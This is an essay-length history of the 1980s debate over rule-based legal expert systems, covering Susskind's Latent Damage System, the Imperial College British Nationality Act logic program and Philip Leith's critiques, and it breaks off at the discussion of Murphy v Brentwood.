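# Philip Leith's critique of legal expert systems and Richard Susskind's early work

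## Susskind's project and the Latent Damage System, 1983 to 1990

Legal expert systems are programs that hold legal knowledge, usually as rules, and apply it to the facts a user enters. From the mid-1980s onwards, Richard Susskind and Philip Leith disagreed about whether such programs could apply the law and give useful advice. Susskind, who had trained in law in Glasgow, argued in an Oxford doctorate that they could, within stated limits. Leith, a computer scientist who moved to a law school in Belfast, thought that they rested on a misunderstanding of both logic and law. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), Leith called the 1980s the decade of such systems, though many of them never became available for the public to test. Susskind and the lawyer Phillip Capper published one that did, the Latent Damage System, in 1988. It covers a small and awkward area of English law,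 the time limit for suing over damage that stayed hidden.

### What a legal expert system is

Most systems of the period were rule-based, meaning that people wrote knowledge into them as explicit if-then rules rather than having the programs learn it from data. A knowledge engineer spent many hours drawing the rules out of an expert and writing them into a collection called the rule base. A program called the inference engine then worked out what followed from the rules and the facts of a case. Commonly, the engine worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as "this claim is in time". It found a rule that would yield that conclusion, then tried to establish the rule's conditions in the same way. When it reached a condition that no rule settled, it displayed a question to the user. The user's answers were linked to the conclusion by a chain of rules, which the program could display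 as its explanation.

Explanations matter more in law than in most other fields. Bench-Capon, in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (1989), explained why with two examples. A mechanic may know that if a car won't start and its headlights are dead, the battery is probably flat. That works as a rule in a fault-finding program, even though it contains no account of electricity. An immigration officer might likewise learn to guess nationality accurately from dress and accent. But a program that stored those guesses could not apply nationality law, because an accent has no legal force. A legal answer is useless without the argument for it, so every rule in the program has to trace back to a statute or case.

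Much of lawyers' interest in expert systems came from money and the shortage of specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law* (1990), a paper in the Denning Law Journal, Susskind expected firms to hand specialist work to less experienced staff, and to charge for the value of a task while the program reduced the hours it took. He also expected programs to treat similar problems alike and to perform consistently from day to day. There was some evidence that a system could pay for itself. Bench-Capon describes one that recovered its development cost in less than a year. The Department of Social Security used it to forecast retirement pensions, in an operation that dealt with more than 300,000 cases a year. Commercial work in law had few comparable results, and Susskind conceded that returns had so far been low, except from American systems for drafting documents. Experts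 were reluctant to give up chargeable hours to work with a knowledge engineer, and few people had enough training in both law and computing to do that job.

### The argument from jurisprudence

Susskind wrote his doctorate between 1983 and 1986. The Modern Law Review published an article from the project in March 1986, and the book came out in 1987. Susskind later placed the article first in a collection, *Essays on law and artificial intelligence* (1993). The article and the 1987 book both have the word "jurisprudential" in their subtitles. Jurisprudence is the philosophy of law, including theories of what law is and how lawyers and judges reason. Susskind claimed that nobody can build a legal expert system without taking a position in jurisprudence.

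To put legal rules into a machine, someone must decide what a legal rule looks like, where one rule stops and the next begins, and what it takes to draw a conclusion from it. Legal philosophers have long argued about these questions, and a programmer who has never read them still answers the questions implicitly in the code. Suppose a statute fixes a time limit in one subsection, defines its starting date in another and explains in a third what counts as knowledge. The knowledge engineer has to choose whether to treat this as one rule with many conditions or as three rules, and the choice affects both the explanation the user reads and the work of updating the program when Parliament amends the Act. In the thesis *SHYSTER* (1993), Popple, an Australian computer scientist who built a competing kind of system, quotes the passage in which Susskind called it "beyond argument" that all expert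 systems in law must conform to some theory about these questions. Susskind therefore advised builders to state their theory openly and to take it from legal philosophers, and suggested that neglect of that literature might explain why no overwhelmingly successful system yet existed.

Legal philosophy raises an obvious difficulty for such programs, which is that legal words have open texture, meaning that it is unsettled whether they cover some cases. The term in this sense comes from H. L. A. Hart, whose *The Concept of Law* (1961) dominated British jurisprudence. Susskind used a version of the standard example in *Critical note—artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*, a review of a book by the American researcher Anne Gardner. A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers a Porsche, but it is unclear whether it covers a skateboard. A program that only makes deductions from rules can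 deal with the Porsche but not the skateboard. Susskind accepted this limit but denied that it made such programs worthless. They could still handle what the review calls "clear cases of the expert domain", which are easy for a specialist but usually very hard for everyone else, so that even a competent solicitor might need a day to find a definite answer.

On this footing the project reached its conclusion, which the abstract of Susskind's *Expert Systems in Law* (1987) gives as the absence of theoretical obstacles to rule-based systems of limited scope. The abstract also mentions a prototype on the Scottish law of divorce. "Limited scope" is doing a lot of work here, and the 1990 paper spells out three limits:

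- The user should be a lawyer or a legally informed person.
- The program should serve as an "intelligent assistant" and not replace the legal expert.
- The program solves problems from legal rules only; it cannot reason from principle, policy or purpose.

A principle here is something like the maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong, which can change the result a rule would otherwise give. The third limit explains the first two, because a program that cannot take a rule's purpose into account should have a user who can.

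Popple grants that every system makes assumptions about law but denies that they need to amount to a jurisprudential theory, since many good lawyers have never read legal philosophy and a program need only work at their level. This is a fair point about skill but a weaker one about design, because a lawyer can drop an unexamined habit as soon as a case goes badly, whereas a bad assumption in a rule base stays until somebody notices and rewrites it.

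Robert Moles, a legal theorist whom Popple cites at length, made a more damaging objection, about how Susskind reached his conclusion. Susskind had claimed to find a consensus in jurisprudence, "albeit of mundane and limited application". Most of his sources were British analytical writers from the mid-1950s onwards, a school inspired by Hart. These writers already thought of law as a system of rules, so it is not surprising that a survey of them found that it was one. Popple calls the claim of consensus absurd, and it is hard to defend.

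The narrower claim, that nothing in principle forbids a limited system, requires only some clear cases, not a consensus, but Moles doubted that there were any. His example was an apparently plain statutory provision on injunctions against domestic violence. The Court of Appeal considered it twice within two weeks, and all six judges agreed that the rule was clear and that no injunction should issue. A special court of five then held that the rule was clear and that the injunction should issue. The example shows that courts can change what a rule means, so an encoded rule can go out of date, but it does not show that rules never settle cases in the meantime. How much of a legal problem the rules settle depends on the area of law, and Capper and Susskind picked a favourable one.

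### The Latent Damage System

A limitation period is a deadline for suing. In negligence the ordinary period was six years from the date the damage occurred, even if no one could have known about it. Owners of buildings with hidden defects could therefore lose their claims before learning of them, and the trade magazine *Building* traces the reform to this perceived unfairness. The *Latent Damage Act 1986*, which came into force in England and Wales that September, added a second period that runs from the claimant's knowledge of the damage, and a final cut-off.

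The Act's five sections are harder than they look. Somebody who buys a damaged house before the damage comes to light gets a fresh right to sue, but for the new time limit the law treats that right as having arisen when the original owner's did. A claimant under a legal disability may get extra time, though never past the final cut-off. If the defendant deliberately concealed the relevant facts, neither of the new limits applies. Transitional provisions determine which of these rules cover events before the Act. Applying the rules takes little philosophy, but it does take patience and remembering every exception when it is relevant.

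Capper, an Oxford academic and co-author of the first book on the statute, supplied the expert knowledge for the program. According to Bench-Capon, who calls the program the Latent Damage Adviser, the rules came mostly from case law that Capper had already digested. Imperial College's earlier program on the British Nationality Act, by contrast, was an attempt to turn the statute itself into logic. Capper and Susskind used Crystal, a commercial "shell", which is an expert system with an empty rule base that the buyer fills in. Crystal offered only propositional logic, in which each statement is true or false as a whole.

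That choice seems inconsistent with Susskind's 1987 book, which said that the need for some deontic logic, a logic of "must" and "may", "would seem beyond dispute". The working system that followed a year later had none. Bench-Capon's explanation is that a person who merely applies settled law can take what the law requires as given. For a solicitor checking a deadline, "the action shall not be brought" means the same as "the action is too late", and ordinary true-or-false statements are enough. The explanation is convincing, but it also means that on this point the program did not need something Susskind's theory had declared necessary.

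Butterworths, the law publisher, sold the program with a hardback book, *Latent Damage Law*. It advertised the book and two floppy disks for £64.50. The disks needed an IBM-compatible PC with 640 kilobytes of memory. The book described how the system was developed and included sample problems. Butterworths made a bolder claim than Susskind, promising in its advertisement that expert systems could reason with "informal and judgmental knowledge" as well as with fixed rules.

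Susskind claimed that the system could give a competent lawyer an answer in five to ten minutes, whereas understanding the Act and its implications would take an estimated five to ten hours. Taken at face value, that is a sixtyfold saving, but the figure is an estimate and compares getting one answer with understanding the Act, which a lawyer can apply to the next client's case. A firm that sees such a problem once in five years may well want only the answer.

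### A claim worked by hand

A hypothetical case shows what a program of this kind has to calculate and what information it needs from its user. A builder lays bad foundations in year 0, and the house suffers damage in year 3. The owner could first have discovered the damage in year 11, and sues the builder for negligence in year 13.

Section 14A of the *Limitation Act 1980*, which the 1986 Act inserted, gives the owner six years from the date on which the right to sue arose, here the date of the damage, or three years from the date of the necessary knowledge, whichever ends later. Section 14B of the same Act sets the final cut-off at fifteen years from the negligent act. If N is the year of the negligent act, D the year of the damage and K the year in which the owner knew or ought to have known, then

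last year for suing = the earlier of (N + 15) and [the later of (D + 6) and (K + 3)].

| Step | Discoverable in year 11 | Discoverable in year 14 | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent act (N) | 0 | 0 | Fact, usually on record |
| Damage occurs (D) | 3 | 3 | Judgement |
| Owner ought to know (K) | 11 | 14 | Judgement |
| Six years from damage | 9 | 9 | Arithmetic |
| Three years from knowledge | 14 | 17 | Arithmetic |
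| Fifteen years from the act | 15 | 15 | Arithmetic |
| Last year for suing | 14 | 15 | Arithmetic |

In the first version, the six-year period expired long ago, but the three-year and fifteen-year periods have not, so the claim in year 13 is in time. In the second version, the three-year period would run to year 17, but the fifteen-year cut-off ends it at year 15, so the owner has one year to claim instead of three. If the damage had become discoverable only in year 16, the owner would have lost the claim before being able to know about it. Section 14B expressly provides for that result.

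The last four rows need only arithmetic. The two above them, on when the damage occurred and when the owner knew of it, are harder. The damage could be dated from when the ground first shifted, when a hairline crack opened behind the plaster, or when the wall visibly moved. Knowledge under the Act means having facts that would lead "a reasonable person" to think the damage serious enough to sue a defendant who admitted liability and could pay. The owner must also know who the defendant is and that the damage was attributable to the act complained of. Knowledge includes whatever the owner "might reasonably have been expected to acquire", with expert help where it was reasonable to seek it.

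Suppose the owner noticed a crack in year 9 and did nothing. If a reasonable owner would have called a surveyor who would have found the cause, the three years ended in year 12 and the claim is late. The outcome therefore depends on an answer that the user has to supply. As Bench-Capon describes it, the program shows the lawyer which questions to answer and what follows from each answer, and the lawyer does the specifically legal reasoning.

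The program can still show a lawyer which facts matter. With knowledge fixed at year 11, a claim brought in year 13 has the same result whatever the date of the damage, up to then. A lawyer new to the Act could spend a week, and a good deal of the client's money, on evidence about when the first crack opened. Trying different answers in the program for a few minutes would show that the argument to prepare for is the one about the surveyor.

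### Two million paths

Susskind has described the program as a huge decision tree with more than two million paths through it, most recently in *Systems vs. Mindsets*, a podcast transcript from the American Arbitration Association. A tree needs few questions to reach that number. Each independent yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths, so twenty-one of them give 2²¹, or 2,097,152. With three possible answers to each question, fourteen questions give more than four and a half million. The real tree was presumably less regular, because some answers end the enquiry early and others open new branches. The number of paths doesn't show how many questions or rules the tree contained, how much Capper knew, or how well the rules captured that knowledge.

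The number of combinations does matter, though. Nobody can check two million outcomes by hand, and in his 1990 paper Susskind lists the difficulty of testing such systems among the main obstacles to building them. The combinations probably also explain why Capper, according to Bench-Capon, was sometimes surprised by the program's answer and decided on reflection that it was right. A person can know every rule in a field without ever having applied them all to some unusual set of facts. The program's ability to do this is an advantage over the unaided expert, even if it is closer to good bookkeeping than to legal insight.

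### Liability for a wrong answer

An error in the program could be expensive, since a client whose lawyer misreads a limitation period may lose the whole claim. In *Reflections on 'How to Think About AI'* (2025), Millard recalls that when they first met, Susskind was seeking legal advice about this risk after Colin Tapper, his doctoral supervisor, had warned that someone might enter the facts of a real case, rely on the output and make a costly mistake. The disks came with every copy of the book, so the authors could not control who used the program this way.

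Ennals, in *Book Reviews*, notes that the conclusion of the 1987 book listed liability for bad advice among the subjects for further work. Three years later, Susskind still had no decided case to report. According to the 1990 paper, an expert system seemed to fall somewhere between a professional adviser, who is liable for careless advice, and a textbook, and some developers would hesitate to put a finished system into use until a court said which it resembled more.

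## Leith's attack on legal logic programming and the replies, 1986 to 1990

Philip Leith thought that legal expert systems misrepresented the law however carefully they were built, whereas developers who worried about liability assumed that their programs would usually be right. Leith had believed in the systems when he started a doctorate on them in a computer science department around 1981, but he came to doubt that a formal notation could capture legal knowledge. He said so in his dissertation, though the department still required him to write a program. Before his examination he moved to the law school at Queen's University Belfast. There he joined a group of legal theorists hostile to H. L. A. Hart, including Robert Moles, who later criticized Susskind.

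Leith recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that the examination went badly. He had dismissed logic programming, in which the programmer writes logical statements and the computer derives answers from them, in a page or two. One examiner was keen on Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, and the examiners asked for a fuller treatment. Leith wrote one and published it in the Computer Journal in December 1986 as *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. It attacked the work of Robert Kowalski's group at Imperial College London, including its program for the British Nationality Act 1981. The journal felt it had to distance itself from the article. The Guardian took up the quarrel in March 1987 and printed a piece by Kowalski in April. Leith later admitted that his tone had been "less measured" than it might have been.

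### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) described the Imperial College program in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, seven months before Leith's article appeared. The Act created several new classes of citizenship and was controversial, and the group hoped that a logical version might clear up some of the argument. The Act was also convenient because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law when the work began in the summer of 1983. Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules. The demonstration version used about 150 of them, all about acquiring citizenship, and ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

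The first provision of the Act concerns people born in the United Kingdom. In plain words, the program's rule for it is:

> X becomes a British citizen at birth under section 1(1) if
> X was born in the United Kingdom on date D;
> D is on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force; and
> on D, at least one of X's parents was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

Suppose a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from the conclusion that he was. Peter must be alive, must have acquired citizenship and must not have lost it. To find out whether he acquired it, the program tries section 1(1) and prompts the user for when and where he was born. The user answers that he was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. The rule also requires a qualifying parent, so the program prompts the user for the name of Peter's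 father, and the user enters William.

The program must also establish whether William is a citizen. He was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1), so the program turns to section 11, which made citizens of most people who held the older status of citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had a right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user confirms that William met both conditions on the last day of 1982. After asking whether Peter has ever renounced his citizenship or been deprived of it, the program reports that he is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can ask why the program needs any piece of information and how it reached its answer.

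Most of these questions are easy, but the one about William's right of abode is not, because answering yes or no requires applying another statute, the 1971 Act. Sergot and colleagues suggest leaving it to a human expert or to a second program for that Act. The Latent Damage System likewise left the user to decide when a reasonable owner would have discovered the damage.

### Leith's case against it

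Leith based his objection on how statutes are used after Parliament passes them. Judges, officials and lawyers interpret the words in a social setting and for some purpose. A program made from the words alone treats legal problems as if people solved them by mechanically applying clear rules, and Leith held that clear rules were a fiction. Legal sources support more than one reading, and judges recognise exceptions that nobody had written down. He granted that legal philosophers already knew this, but said it was new to people in artificial intelligence.

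Leith argued that many lawyers welcomed the idea of a legal expert system because of Hart, who taught that most law has a settled core surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". British law schools had taught this view to a generation of students, and it suited the new technology because a developer could put the core into a rule base and leave the penumbra to humans. But if lawyers don't agree on a core, a rule base contains only one person's reading of the law, presented as the law itself.

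The rest of Leith's argument concerns logic. Susan Haack's *Philosophy of Logics* quotes the philosopher P. F. Strawson on the ordinary words that students learn to read logical symbols as. Strawson thought that "not" and "and" were the least misleading of these readings and that the others, including "if … then", were "definitely wrong". A Prolog program consists almost entirely of if-then statements. Leith concluded that the Imperial group was forcing legislation into a notation whose main connective the group misread, and that it had never explained why its reading was right.

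### Three kinds of "if"

Leith made the point about logic worse when he restated it in 2010, because he conflated counterfactuals, logical implications and program rules, which are different things. He wrote that the group's chief error was to suppose that counterfactuals could represent legal causation, and he explained a counterfactual as "simply the notion of logical implication", which the Prolog team wrote as an if-then statement.

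A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if the facts had been different, such as "if Peter had been born in Paris, he would not have become a citizen under section 1(1)". In elementary logic, the implication P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. The implication "if Peter was born in Paris, then he is Prime Minister" is therefore true merely because Peter was not born in Paris. But nobody would accept the corresponding counterfactual, that being born in Paris would have made him Prime Minister. Differences like this are why philosophers distrust "if … then" as a reading of the logical symbol.

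A rule in a program does less than either. Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, describes it as no more than a licence to infer a particular conclusion. His example is a rule that someone is a bachelor if he is male and unmarried, which does not oblige any unmarried man to be a bachelor. If a condition of a rule is false, the program draws no conclusion from that rule and tries another, so the oddity about Paris causes no problem.

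The Imperial group's article also avoids the confusion about counterfactuals that Leith charges them with. The Act contains real counterfactuals, such as a clause about a person who would have become a citizen by descent "but for his having died". Sergot and colleagues say that their form of logic cannot deal with such conditions adequately. They instead wrote one set of rules for people alive when the Act came into force, and another for people who had died earlier but had met all the other requirements. They called this solution extremely tedious and not entirely satisfactory.

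Part of the criticism survives the correction, but it concerns "not", one of the two words that Strawson thought least misleading. Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it has failed. This works well for exceptions. If nobody can show that an exception applies to William, the program assumes that it doesn't. But the Act also treats a newborn baby found abandoned as born in the United Kingdom to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. The natural translation has a double negative, since the baby is a citizen if it is *not* the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent.

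Suppose that nobody knows who the parents are, and that the program reads both negatives as failure to prove:

1. It cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby was not born to one.
3. The baby then fails the test, and the program cannot make it a citizen under this provision.

That is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The authors noticed the problem and avoided it by having the program ask the user for the negative information. It asks only after both parents have been identified, so a foundling of unknown parentage counts as a citizen.

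This is better evidence for Leith than the passage about counterfactuals. Sadri and the others could see that the result was wrong because they knew what the provision was for. They could not have found the error from the notation alone. Their general warning about reading "not" as failure to prove supports Leith in the same way. That reading is safe only if the program contains every route to the conclusion, and whether some other Act offers another route is a question for a lawyer. Even the word "parent" needed several attempts. Under the Act, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but a later marriage can make a child legitimate, so the program had to record who was whose parent on which date.

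The example also counts against Leith, because the translation revealed a gap in the Act. If the foundling's parents are later identified and neither qualifies, the reason for treating the child as a citizen disappears, yet the Act does not provide for this. A lawyer could read the section many times without noticing the gap. The group thought logic might help with drafting legislation as well as applying it, and this example illustrates how.

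### What the logic programmers had claimed

Much of the attack does not apply to the 1986 article because its authors had already limited their claims. They said they had not tackled the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning" and wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. They had tested the program on few people, real or invented, and never meant to turn it into a working service. Where the Act uses a vague phrase such as "good character", the program assumes that the condition holds and qualifies its answer, concluding for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, classes the program as a proof of concept in its assessment *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022).

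Kowalski and Sergot had been less careful elsewhere. In 1980 Kowalski wrote in answer to a questionnaire that "there is only one intelligent way to process information", namely deduction. Sergot wrote in 1982 that the law, once expressed in suitable logic, could work as "a program which interprets the law". Leith quotes both statements, and he denied the second. A program that asks its user whether Peter is of good character has not interpreted those words. Leith was right about these statements, but the program itself was more modest than they were.

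Leith directed his argument about Hart at the wrong people. The nationality article doesn't list *The Concept of Law* among its references, and its authors came to statutes from logic and computing, not from legal philosophy. His explanation fits the lawyers better, and best of all Susskind, who built his theory largely on Hart's school.

Ennals, who reviewed Susskind's 1987 book, said that Leith had misconstrued the enterprise and its objectives but had correctly diagnosed the knowledge engineers' lack of legal knowledge. This was a concession from Kowalski's side, since Ennals had worked under Kowalski from 1980 on logic programming in education. A student had translated the Act without a lawyer, which supports this diagnosis. Ennals hoped that Susskind's book would end what he called a "dialogue of the deaf". He thought its conclusions were compatible with those of the logic programmers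 but more likely to persuade lawyers, because they came from someone trained in law.

In 1990, Kowalski and Sergot distinguished simple programs, which hold one fixed interpretation of a text, from more complex ones, which hold several interpretations that may conflict. A logic program therefore need not treat a statute as having only one meaning. For example, it can include two readings of "settled in the United Kingdom" and derive who is a citizen under each. It still cannot predict which reading a court will adopt, which may be all that a client with an upcoming hearing needs to know.

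### Can a program have rules if the law doesn't?

Moles put the Belfast objection more generally, arguing that law is not a set of rules, so any rule-based program must distort it. Bench-Capon, who had worked with Sergot on the representation of law, answered by supposing that Moles was entirely right and that judges awarded some welfare benefit to whomever they chose. A programmer could still write a rule that a claimant gets the benefit if the judge finds the claimant deserving. The program would be almost useless, but it would describe the law correctly. The programmer could then add conditions, such as being over 65 and living in the United Kingdom, and leave the judge to decide whether each is met.

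Real legislation is often such a mixture, as Bench-Capon had seen while working for the Department of Health and Social Security. One benefit went to married women who had not paid enough National Insurance and were incapable both of paid work and of "a substantial amount" of their normal household duties. The drafters chose "substantial" to leave room for judgement, since they could hardly define household duties. Adjudicators then differed so widely that a tribunal had to settle the meaning. Its interpretation was more generous than the government had wanted, and Parliament changed the law.

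Bench-Capon's example shows that fixed conditions and judgement can work together in one statute. It also shows that the meaning of a single word changed twice after the statute was drafted, as Leith would have predicted. Bench-Capon accepts that the user must treat each answer as a legal decision or as a forecast of someone else's decision. The program must also distinguish a rule taken from a statute from a generalisation about past cases, such as "judges have always found widows deserving", which does not bind judges. He concedes that the criticism may be fair for the original nationality program but denies that it applies to most later work.

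In 2001 Kowalski explained why programmers had not given up their usual languages for logic programming. He wrote that it had failed to live up to some of its most ambitious promises, and that if it had been as good as its supporters believed, it would have had the place that Java then occupied. Leith quotes this as an admission that the method could not live up to its hype, but the remark has little to do with law, since a language that most programmers do not adopt can still suit statutes.

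### Popple's proposal to add cases

In *Legal Expert Systems*, Popple (1990) agreed that rules were not enough but drew a more practical conclusion. The article cites neither Leith nor Susskind. The Belfast criticism entered the article through Moles, whom Popple quotes at length and thanks for comments.

Popple's argument is based on how lawyers use earlier decisions. No two cases have exactly the same facts. A lawyer who likes the result of an earlier case argues that the differences don't matter, and one who dislikes it looks for a difference that does. A programmer could reduce a line of cases to a rule that gives an answer, but the lawyer needs material for an argument in court, and the rule leaves that material out.

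An Australian program called FINDER already worked with cases directly. It dealt with disputes between the finder of a lost object and someone else who claimed it. An expert chose the leading cases and the facts that mattered in them. The program weighted each fact by how much it varied from case to case, then found the decided case most like the new one. It also found the closest case that had gone the other way and listed the differences, so that a lawyer could see what the opponent would argue. Popple proposed a program that would combine the two methods by applying rules from the statute until it met a term of open texture, and then turning to the cases.

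In a latent damage claim, this would help where the rules give no answer. If the owner saw a crack and did nothing for two years, the most similar cases decided each way would be more useful than a question about what a reasonable person would have done. But in 1990 this was only a proposal, and as far as Popple knew, nobody had built such a combination. It also does not fully answer Leith's criticism, because somebody must still decide which facts of a case belong on the list. If the expert leaves out the fact on which a future judge will distinguish the case, the program will never suggest it.

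### Pragmatists and purists

In *Pragmatism and purism in artificial intelligence and legal reasoning* (1989), Susskind defended the Latent Damage System against theoretical criticism. In his terms, pragmatists build working systems and ignore the theoretical problems, while purists study the nature of law and intelligence and don't care whether anyone can sell the result. According to the abstract, he used the Latent Damage System to answer "conceivable" purist objections from jurisprudence and artificial intelligence. He then criticised the pragmatists' methods and concluded that the only sound course was "pragmatism within a purist framework".

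The abstract does not name Leith or any other critic, and the word "conceivable" suggests that Susskind thought of the objections himself. The distinction between purists and pragmatists helps answer people who criticise a practical tool for not being a theory of law. Susskind counted himself a purist in jurisprudence and a pragmatist in artificial intelligence. Leith fits neither description well. He attacked the theory behind these programs, as a purist might, but he also complained that the logic programmers had neglected the real job of supporting lawyers in their work, which would not have bothered a purist as Susskind defined the term.

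In another 1989 paper, Susskind listed eleven ways in which the jurisprudence of the purist framework had helped with the system, from choosing the software to identifying the system's limits and its users. Bench-Capon accepts that it may have helped these particular authors but denies that it is essential. He had reached much the same view as Susskind about who should use such a system, and for what, just by thinking through his reply to Moles.

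Leith published a second critical article in 1986, in the magazine Computers and Law. Its title, "Legal expert systems: misunderstanding the legal process", covers Susskind's kind of program as well as Kowalski's. In the notes to his 2010 account, Leith lists the pieces in The Guardian, including Kowalski's, but no exchange with Susskind. He mentions the Latent Damage System there only briefly, mainly as an aid for expert users dealing with six pages of dense legislation.

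## Leith's 2010 account of the failure, tested on the Latent Damage System

Leith gave up the technical side of legal computing around 1990. He returned to the argument over legal expert systems in 2010 with *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, which a second journal reprinted in 2016. He offers the paper as a personal viewpoint, and much of its evidence comes from his own career and earlier writing. He argues that legal expert systems never had any success and tries to explain why so many people had expected them to succeed.

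Apart from the arguments about logic and Hart, Leith's charges concern the whole field. He mentions the Latent Damage System only in passing and reports no test of it or figures on its use, so how well the charges fit the system is an open question.

### Did anyone use it?

People building legal expert systems took much of their confidence from three American programs of the 1970s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules, MYCIN recommended drugs for infections, and PROSPECTOR assessed sites for mineral exploration. People argued that if programs could do that, they could surely manage law, which looked easier. Leith accepts that the programs worked in the laboratory but denies that they succeeded anywhere else. Doctors did not use MYCIN once it moved to hospital wards. PROSPECTOR's developers wrote to a journal in 1985 to say that its supposed "hundred million dollar success story"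 had no factual basis. DENDRAL's team admitted that users did not always report back, and added, "To some extent this is one sign of a successful application." Leith thinks most programmers would take such silence to mean that nobody was using the program.

The evidence on DENDRAL is weaker than the rest. The same team reported that some chemists had run the program on a Stanford machine and that a few had copied it to their own machines. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) quotes a Stanford history page that describes DENDRAL as a significant tool in academic and industrial laboratories. But Stanford built DENDRAL, and neither account gives the number of users.

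These three histories remove a reason for optimism about legal programs, but they can't show what happened to any particular one. The pension forecasting system at the Department of Social Security recovered its cost within a year, which is enough to refute the claim that nothing ever worked.

Searches for information on the Latent Damage System turned up no sales figures, user counts, independent tests or updated editions. Law journal reviews from 1988 and 1989 would be the first place to look for a test, since they may describe a trial by an outside lawyer. Susskind said on the American Arbitration Association podcast that he thinks the system was the world's first commercial AI system for lawyers, but that doesn't show how many people bought it.

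Even sales figures would not show how much the system was used. Butterworths advertised the package in a journal for people who built such systems, and recommended it to anyone "contemplating the use and development" of artificial intelligence, inside or outside law. Some buyers probably wanted the book's account of how to make an expert system and had no client with a latent damage claim. Leith's charge of little use is therefore unproved for this system, but nobody has produced evidence to refute it, including the people who were best placed to do so and had good reason to.

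### What users needed

Leith argues that legal expert systems went unused because developers never studied the people they were building for. Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN, concluded that experts decide for themselves how to work and ignore tools that do not help them work that way. Leith's legal example is CASE, a program that David Bainbridge designed to help magistrates with sentencing and that never got beyond demonstrations. Bainbridge expected that structuring the rules would itself improve decisions, because magistrates would no longer have to remember the authorities and could concentrate on matters within their discretion, such as the aims of a sentence.

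Leith asks why magistrates would want such a system when they trusted their own judgement. He adds that Pat Carlen's *Magistrates' Justice* had described their work in 1976, and that technical law did not seem to be the hard part of it. Most English magistrates are also lay people with a legally trained clerk to ask. The example is a good one, though a system can fail to leave the demonstration stage for other reasons, such as lack of money.

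For a solicitor with a latent damage claim, unlike a magistrate, the technical law is the hard part, and the solicitor may never have seen the Act before. A program that works out the deadline takes away no discretion that the solicitor values. Solicitors therefore had a real need for such a program, but only rarely. When a claim does come in, the firm has to remember that it owns the disks, find a suitable computer and trust a program that nobody in the office has used before. Leith recalls that lawyers in the early 1980s could barely use a word processor.

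Susskind had seen this danger. In the 1990 paper, he wrote that enthusiasts often overlooked whether a system would suit the organisation meant to use it. He thought some users would feel de-skilled and others would lack the confidence to operate a computer. He predicted that many systems would count as failures because their organisations had not accepted them. This warning to developers is close to the charge Leith made twenty years later from the other side of the debate, but there is no sign that Capper and Susskind studied users.

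Leith goes too far when he says that the field was really proposing the "robotisation of lawyers". Susskind had proposed only an assistant for legally informed users, and he expected experts to spend the time they saved on harder problems. Leith's own article supports this reading by listing the Latent Damage System among programs for expert users. "Robotisation" better describes the views of the funders Leith remembers, who thought they could take a few experts away for some days and come back with the rules. It also fits Butterworths' promise of programs that reason with judgemental knowledge.

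### Law as a contest

For *The Barrister's World*, Leith and John Morison interviewed barristers about how they worked. The barristers valued knowing procedure above knowing the law itself, because procedure was how they got things done for a client. One said that fancy arguments were no help "if the guy is lying", and that judges soon tired of an advocate who arrived every day with five or six authorities. Another thought that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith concludes that law is "agonistic", meaning that each side's position develops in confrontation with the other's. He calls the idea of two lawyers waving rival printouts at a judge ludicrous, and argues that expert systems contained the part of a lawyer's knowledge that mattered least.

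The interviews are the best evidence in the article, because they record what lawyers said about their work. But barristers spend their time on disputes that other people have failed to settle, so a sample of barristers leaves out the solicitor who tells a client that the deadline passed three years ago and closes the file.

One barrister Leith cites also complicates his argument. This barrister, who did licensing work, never went to court without the standard textbook, because earlier cases had defined every word of the statute and breweries would pay to argue the smallest point. Latent damage is more like licensing than a day in a crowded county court, since the statute is dense and the sums are large. A lawyer doing that kind of work needs the rules close at hand, but the other side will contest them, which is a problem for a program that contains only one reading.

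In the case of the house with bad foundations, the two solicitors get conflicting printouts. The owner's solicitor enters year 11 as the date of knowledge, which puts the claim in time. The builder's solicitor enters year 9, when the owner first noticed a crack, which makes it late. Both printouts follow correctly from the dates entered, and Leith is right that no judge could choose between them just by reading them.

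A month before the hearing, though, they would have been useful. Leith says that many cases settle at the door of the court because that is when an advocate first explains how strong the other side's case is. A solicitor who had run the program with the opponent's dates would have known part of this much earlier. The program could not have helped with the rest, such as whether the owner would make a convincing witness.

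### Murphy v Brentwood

Leith calls the rule base "static and conservative", while real law is dynamic. This criticism can be tested on the Latent Damage System because the House of Lords changed the law of negligence two years after the system came out. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council*, decided in July 1990, a homeowner had sued the council for approving the plans of a badly designed concrete foundation. The house had cracked, and Murphy sold it for £35,000 less than it would have fetched in good condition. The council could have been liable under *Anns v Merton* (1977), but seven Law Lords overruled *Anns*. They held that the owner had suffered a financial loss, not an injury or damage to other property, and that negligence did not cover such a loss. The same reasoning protected builders.

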